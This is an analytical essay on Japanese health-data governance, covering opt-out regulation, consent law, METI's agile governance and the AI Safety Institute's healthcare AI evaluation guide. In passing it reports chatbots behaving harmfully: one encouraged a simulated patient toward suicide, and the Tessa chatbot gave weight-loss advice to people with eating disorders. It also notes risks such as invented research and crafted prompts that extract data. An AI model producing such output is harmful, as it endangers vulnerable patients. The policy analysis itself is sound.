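Some misuse is discovered only after it has done harm. If a clinic employee looks up a neighbour's psychiatric record and tells the family, the log can be used to identify the employee, but the disclosure cannot be undone. Requiring consent would not have prevented this if the neighbour had agreed to join the network. A neighbour who had refused would have had no shared record to look up, but exit-based regulation without a right to refuse removes that option.

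The threat of punishment could deter some misuse. The authors want penalties for breaking the rules, but they consider it too early to introduce administrative fines under the APPI or lawsuits by consumer groups to stop misuse and recover losses. Their caution is surprising, because a system that asks patients to give up control at the start needs strong remedies for later misuse.

Removing names does not always hide people either. Seven women gave birth in Kibichuo in the 2024 fiscal year, after years in which nobody had. Even without names, a dataset listing the town and month of each birth could let residents identify some of them. The authors recommend releasing as little data as possible and masking details. A stronger safeguard, which the March 2024 report describes in connection with genome research, is to let approved scientists analyse records inside a controlled system and take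 away only the results. Someone still has to check that the results do not identify a patient.

The hardest problem is that Japan's public bodies may lack the capacity to supervise how data is used. The Board of Audit found that prefectures had paid too little attention to the networks they subsidised, including some that nobody was using. Officials who miss this are unlikely to notice subtle misuse of data. Fujita and colleagues acknowledge that most local governments have almost no one who can analyse health data, and that civil servants usually change posts after about three years. They recommend that these governments hire universities or think tanks to do the analysis and train officials to commission it well. That may produce better policy, but these institutions often want the data for their own research, so they would be poor auditors of its use.

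### The European comparison

Fujita and colleagues' main foreign model is the European Health Data Space (EHDS), a European Union law adopted in 2025. It helps patients use their records in other member states and creates a common procedure for secondary use. As Fujita and colleagues describe it, each country sets up a health data access body. A researcher or company applies to that body, which examines the purpose of the request. If the body approves, it obtains the data from hospitals or registers and removes identifying details. The applicant then works in a secure environment and cannot download personal data. Users must publish their results and can face penalties for misuse.

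This is exit-based regulation run by an institution, but the final law also gives people a right to opt out of secondary use. The European Commission's first draft had no opt-out, and members of the European Parliament objected that people should have more control over their own records. Fujita and his co-authors regard the opt-out as a compromise and would prefer Japan to follow the earlier draft, with controls that depend on the risk of each use.

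The comparison with the EU weakens their case, because the EU will still let people refuse even though it will have permit authorities, secure environments and penalties. The authors would give Japanese patients less power to refuse before Japan has equivalent institutions. An opt-out can make a database less representative if certain groups leave, but it also gives people some protection when supervision fails and shows officials how far the public trusts them.

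The authors also cite the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's principles for research on people, which the association revised in October 2024. The declaration allows secondary research on stored data without consent only if consent is impossible or impracticable to obtain and an ethics committee approves. The authors take this exception as support for exit-based regulation, though their own proposal goes further.

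### Consent in the privacy law

Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, has moved some way in their direction. In February 2025 it put forward four changes to the APPI's consent rules, all of which affect medicine:

- Organisations could share data without consent to produce statistics or other general results that no longer relate to individuals, including some AI development.
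- They could do without consent where the circumstances show that the use does not go against the person's wishes.
- The existing exception for protecting life or public health would apply more widely. At present an organisation must show that consent is difficult to obtain, and under the proposal another good reason could be enough.
- Hospitals could rely on the exception for academic research, which universities already use.

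Fujita and colleagues welcomed all four. They hoped the second would free regional networks from having to ask every patient, and wanted clear guidelines so that cautious hospitals would use the third. They also warned against justifying loose standards merely by calling something "academic research", and wanted more work on the position of older people who can no longer consent.

The April 2026 bill included a version of the statistical exception. The exception's conditions on disclosure and on the recipient apply to how the data is used, so it is a form of exit-based regulation. It is much narrower than the general shift the two reports call for.

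### TRIAD

The second report also proposed a local trial of its approach, which the team had lacked the time and money to carry out. Fujita's current project, Trust-Resilience-Intelligence Across Data Governance (TRIAD), takes up that work. According to the Tokyo Foundation's *TRIAD* page, the project is working with Chino City, Shinshu University, the Tokyo Medical Association and Niigata Prefecture to examine exit-based regulation of local data sharing. Chino is a sensible choice because the difficulty of obtaining consent had already come up in earlier interviews there.

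TRIAD also plans to work with the OECD and Japan's Digital Agency to develop a framework for DFFT that would not be specific to healthcare, and with the World Health Organization (WHO) and Japan's AI Safety Institute to propose ways of certifying medical AI. The Tokyo Foundation promises policy briefs, interim and final reports, a casebook for the WHO, checklists for AI and a book. It hopes to influence revisions of the APPI and the Next Generation Healthcare Infrastructure Act.

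In June 2026 the project's page listed one recent article, on what fifteen years of crises in Japan mean for healthcare policy in disasters, and no results from Chino or Niigata.

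## Medical AI and agile governance

In 2020, when his grant on bringing medical AI into use ended, Fujita published two studies of trust. With Arisa Ema, who studies technology and society, and Katsue Nagakura, he proposed classifying medical AI systems by their effect on patients and on the work of health staff, as well as by their technical requirements. A program that reads chest X-rays, for example, has little effect if it gives a second opinion after the radiologist, but a large one if it decides which X-rays the radiologist sees at all.

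The title of the other study, an experiment with the psychologist Ryosuke Yokoi and others, states its result: *Artificial Intelligence Is Trusted Less than a Doctor in Medical Treatment Decisions*. The subtitle names two influences on trust, perceived care and value similarity, meaning whether people feel that whoever treats them cares about them and shares their values. Neither depends on accuracy, so a more accurate program would not necessarily be trusted more.

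Both studies came before ChatGPT, and later evidence is more mixed. The Tokyo Foundation's *Three proposals for the use of generative AI in the medical field* (2024), which the foundation lists as an output of the programme Fujita led, mentions many studies that favour human doctors and attributes this to culture. It also mentions recent reports that chatbots answer patients better and with more empathy than doctors do, and a 2022 report of a chatbot encouraging a simulated patient to commit suicide.

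If people trust doctors partly because doctors seem to care, a chatbot that sounds sympathetic could gain their trust without being any safer. Somebody therefore has to check whether that trust is justified, and keep checking as the software changes. Agile governance is the Japanese economy ministry's general approach to such problems.

### What agile governance means

METI set out the idea in four reports by a study group. The first, in 2020, called for redesigning law for "Society 5.0", the government's name for a society in which digital systems act directly on the physical world. The second, in 2021, was a guide to designing and implementing agile governance. The 2022 report explained the whole model, and the 2025 report covered penalties and liability.

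In the 2022 report, METI contrasts the model with traditional regulation, in which ministries divide the economy by industry, set detailed duties and punish firms that breach them. Such rules soon go out of date, and companies now know far more about their technology than officials do. It can also be hard to identify who caused an accident when several systems interact.

Three features distinguish agile governance. Companies, government and citizens all take part. They keep revising their goals and systems. The framework is also layered: it has general rules on matters such as privacy and competition, more specific rules for sectors such as healthcare, and shared services, such as digital identity, that every sector can use.

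One of METI's examples comes from the law on high-pressure gas, which normally requires plants to shut down once a year for a safety inspection. Since 2017, a plant with real-time sensors and an advanced risk-management system has been able to run for up to eight years without stopping, though it must still carry out inspections.

The cycle at the centre of the model is easier to follow with a medical case. Suppose a hospital wants software to draft discharge summaries from patients' notes:

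1. **Analyse conditions and risks.** Doctors are short of time, but the software may invent an allergy or leave out a drug.
2. **Set goals.** The hospital wants less paperwork and no increase in medication errors. If these conflict, it has to balance them.
3. **Design the system.** This covers rules and organisation as well as technology. The hospital chooses a model, requires a doctor to sign each summary and appoints a team to handle errors.
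4. **Put it into operation.** The hospital tells patients and other outsiders what it is doing and answers for the results.
5. **Evaluate.** It discovers that busy doctors are signing summaries without reading them, and redesigns the process.

Steps three to five form an inner loop, which METI compares to the plan-do-check-act routine that many companies already use. The hospital also reconsiders the risks and the goals themselves in an outer loop, because repeating only the inner loop could make it better at meeting an outdated goal. For example, patients might start reading their summaries at home, and the text would then have to make sense to them as well as to their doctors.

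METI gives companies the central role and expects them to help write and monitor the rules. Government becomes a "facilitator" that brings people together and gives firms reasons to behave well. Citizens are supposed to contribute their values and judgements, although METI concedes that they currently have limited opportunities to influence policy.

### Penalties and liability

METI's *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION Ver.4* (2025) is largely an attempt to give companies a reason to do this work. The study group argued that existing regulation, penalties and liability are based on the assumption that someone can define correct conduct in advance, which is often impossible with complex AI systems.

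Its main example is a car with driver assistance. The driver must take over if the system does something unexpected. In 2020 a Yokohama court convicted a driver who had become very sleepy while using such a system and caused a fatal accident. But research suggests that people pay less attention when a machine does most of the work, and even trained baggage inspectors get worse at spotting dangerous items when these are very rare. Punishing the driver may therefore do little to prevent future accidents. Detailed design rules may not help either, because researchers do not yet know which design is safest, and making the manufacturer liable for everything could discourage it from developing the technology.

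The 2025 report calls for reforming all three parts of the law together, so that they reward the same behaviour:

- **Civil liability.** Developers and suppliers would pay for harm even if nobody proved negligence. They would then have a financial reason to find the best safety measures themselves and to share information with the makers of connected systems.
- **An exemption.** A company would escape liability for a risk that nobody had recognised, provided it had searched for risks properly. Insurance would cover ordinary risks, and a collective compensation scheme could cover harm from the unrecognised ones.
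- **Criminal penalties.** Under a deferred prosecution agreement, a company admits the facts, cooperates with investigators, compensates victims, pays a penalty and prevents a recurrence. In return, the prosecutor postpones the case. METI presents this as a suggestion made in the study group.
- **Regulation.** Authorities could certify organisations that are able to manage changing risks, since a certificate for one version of a product soon goes out of date.

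The common principle is that, after an accident, a company should have to explain what happened and correct it. It would be blamed mainly for failing to do so, and less for the accident itself.

The exemption is the weakest part, because a court applying it would have to decide whether the company had looked hard enough for the risk. That is close to the negligence inquiry that strict liability is supposed to avoid. A patient harmed by a medical chatbot would also need access to the company's internal tests to challenge its account.

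The scheme is also demanding for Japanese firms. METI notes that Japan came 62nd out of 63 countries for business agility in a 2022 ranking by IMD, a Swiss business school.

### The AI Promotion Act and the argument over soft law

Japan has mostly governed AI through soft law, meaning guidelines and principles that carry no legal penalty. In 2024 METI and the communications ministry combined several earlier documents into one set of AI guidelines for businesses. The following year the government introduced an AI bill, which Parliament passed as the AI Promotion Act. The act contains no penalties and leaves soft law as the main method of control, as Fujita (藤田) and colleagues observed while it was still a bill.

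Binding law still applies to much of medicine. A hospital that enters patients' records into a generative AI system must comply with the APPI, and software that influences diagnosis or treatment may need approval as a medical device. The soft-law approach matters most for products outside those laws, such as a chatbot that gives general health advice.

The obvious criticism is that a company can ignore a guideline when following it would cost money. Fujita and colleagues make a similar criticism, that Japan's guidelines cannot compel anyone and the risk to patients makes some regulation necessary. METI's 2022 report includes an example from outside medicine. According to documents that a former Facebook employee disclosed in 2021, the company's own research had found that 13.5% of teenage girls on Instagram said the app made thoughts of suicide worse. METI recounts the accusation that the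 company took no countermeasures. If that is right, Facebook carried out the evaluation step of the cycle but did not act on the result.

Defenders of soft law reply that a detailed statute would soon be out of date and could stop useful products before anyone had tried them. Guidelines can also have more force than they seem to. Fujita and colleagues point to clinical guidelines, which no law requires doctors to follow but which courts use as the standard of care in malpractice cases.

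This argument works well for hospitals and doctors, who already owe their patients a professional duty. It is much weaker for a company selling a wellness app, which has no comparable professional standard to give the guideline force. METI's liability reforms would put some pressure on such companies, but the AI Promotion Act does not include those reforms.

### Fujita's part in it

Fujita's connection to agile governance is through health data. The second APPA paper, of which he was a lead author, used the term in 2021 for one of its ways of reviewing access to data. He did not originate the idea. Hiroki Habuka, a lawyer, wrote much of METI's work on it, and at C4IR Japan Fujita's colleague Teruka Sumiya presented it.

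The clearest evidence is in the law chapter of the second Tokyo Foundation report, where Fujita and colleagues call agile governance "indispensable" (不可欠) to digital healthcare because the technology changes so quickly. They define it as a framework for revising rules as circumstances change, and want to combine it with exit-based regulation. Fujita endorsed the passage as a co-author of the report but may not have written it, because the chapter does not name its authors.

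The definition keeps the revision of rules from METI's version but leaves out the two loops, the layers and the reform of liability. The chapter relies more on co-regulation, in which the state sets a legal framework and professional or industry bodies write the detailed rules. It cites the EU as a model because the EU's AI law is strict but leaves room for companies' voluntary rules.

They want rules for generative AI at three levels. The government would decide how the laws on medical devices and medical practice apply, and when developers may train models on public health databases. Companies would continue to write guidelines, but within a co-regulatory system. Users would get advice on safe use, which should cover patients as well as staff. Many organisations banned ChatGPT when it appeared, and the authors consider such bans unenforceable.

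They also propose digitising guidelines and using generative AI to analyse and help update them. This could save work, since Japan has many overlapping medical guidelines. But someone would have to check the model's suggestions, especially for revisions to the rules that govern similar models.

Their main safeguard is to have a doctor or care professional make the final check on an AI's output. Japanese rules currently treat medical AI as an aid to the doctor, who remains responsible for the decision. METI's driving example suggests that a doctor who has approved five hundred correct summaries may not notice a mistake in the next one, and holding the doctor liable would not make the mistake easier to see. The authors acknowledge that Japan has no settled rules on sharing responsibility for AI, but do not discuss whether people can supervise it reliably.

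They recommend that regions share systems and staff across at least a whole prefecture, because generative AI needs computing power, money and trained staff, all of which are scarce in rural Japan. They would start with uses that have worked elsewhere and that existing staff can handle. Agile governance would add to the work because it requires hospitals to keep evaluating their systems, and a small hospital that can barely run a system will struggle to do that.

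### Revising rules and policing use

Fujita and colleagues do not explain in detail how agile governance and exit-based regulation fit together. The two are easy to confuse because both continue once a system is in use. One way to tell them apart is by what happens when something goes wrong.

Suppose a hospital lets an AI company use patients' records to improve a program that predicts heart failure, and the company also uses the records to design advertising. Under exit-based regulation, an auditor finds the misuse in the logs and the hospital cuts off access. Now suppose the company follows every rule, but the program works badly for women because the approved data includes too few of them. The auditor would find no misuse. Agile governance is meant to change the rules themselves in such cases, perhaps by requiring tests on different groups of patients.

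Exit-based regulation and agile governance could each make up for a weakness in the other. Audit records show which rules are failing, and regular revision prevents auditors from enforcing rules that no longer make sense. But combining them creates a difficulty for patients. Under exit-based regulation, a patient may never have consented to the use of a record, and under agile governance the conditions of that use can change later. METI's answer is to involve the people affected in each revision. Involving them takes more than publishing the new rules, and would be hardest when patients are too ill to take part.

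### The healthcare evaluation guide

On 3 April 2026 Japan's AI Safety Institute published a guide to evaluating the safety of AI in healthcare. Fujita's TRIAD project held a webinar about it on 16 June, with two speakers from Ubie, a Japanese health-technology company. *AISI『ヘルスケア領域におけるAIセーフティ評価観点ガイド』の策定とその意義* (2026) ("The AI Safety Institute's healthcare evaluation guide and its significance"), by Inoue (井上) and Kazama (風間), describes how companies wrote the guide and what it covers.

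The guide is for businesses that build products on an existing language model. It covers only systems that generate text and do not count as medical devices. Some of these are for health workers, such as tools that draft documents or search the medical literature, and others are for the public, such as health chatbots, mental health apps and medication reminders. The guide probably would not cover the depression software that first brought Fujita into medical AI, because that software analyses patients' speech and behaviour to help with diagnosis.

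It applies the institute's ten general criteria to healthcare:

| What developers check | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Harmful output | The system encourages self-harm or recommends a treatment with no evidence behind it |
| False information | It invents research or gives the wrong details about a drug |
| Fairness and inclusion | Some groups of patients get worse answers |
| High-risk or unintended use | People use an ordinary product as if it were a medical device |
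| Privacy | Health information leaks or someone misuses it |
| Security | An attacker uses a crafted prompt to alter or extract data |
| Explainability | Staff act on an answer without knowing its basis |
| Robustness | Dialect, abbreviations or unusual terms produce unreliable answers |
| Data quality | Answers rely on wrong or outdated medical data |
| Verifiability | Nobody can trace the cause of a failure afterwards |

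Developers apply the criteria in five phases: designing the product, choosing a model, building the product, testing it and running it. To limit harmful output, they first define which risks they will accept. They then compare how well different models avoid dangerous answers, add filters to the input and output, test the result and monitor it in use. The testing phase can include outside experts and "red teams", who try to make the system fail.

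The guide's example of harmful output comes from Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders. In 2023 it recommended calorie limits and ways to lose weight, and the American charity that ran it took it offline. The advice might have seemed harmless in a general diet app, which is why anyone writing a medical guide needs to consider who will read the answer.

The fourth criterion is probably the hardest to apply. A company can label its chatbot as general information and tell users to see a doctor, but some will still use it to decide whether their chest pain is serious. The company can find this out only by studying how people use the product, and it may be reluctant to do so if the results could require it to apply for approval as a medical device.

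Inoue and Kazama call the guide a "living document" and plan to update it for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. They argue that too much regulation would upset the balance between safety and innovation, and that companies should act voluntarily and help the government write workable rules. Their position is very close to METI's model, in which firms become rule-makers.

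It also means that the industry has written many of the criteria for judging its own products. Ubie led the working group, and the participants included MICIN, whose ethics committee Fujita had chaired. These companies know where their products fail, which makes their advice valuable, but they also benefit from criteria that their products can meet. The guide includes outside evaluation among its methods, but following the guide is voluntary.

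That may change, as the group plans to study in the 2026 fiscal year how compliance could lead to certification or become part of existing schemes. TRIAD has a similar aim for medical AI in its plans with the AI Safety Institute. Certification would give companies a commercial reason to follow the guide, but a certificate for a chatbot would need either an expiry date or a new test whenever the company changed the underlying model.
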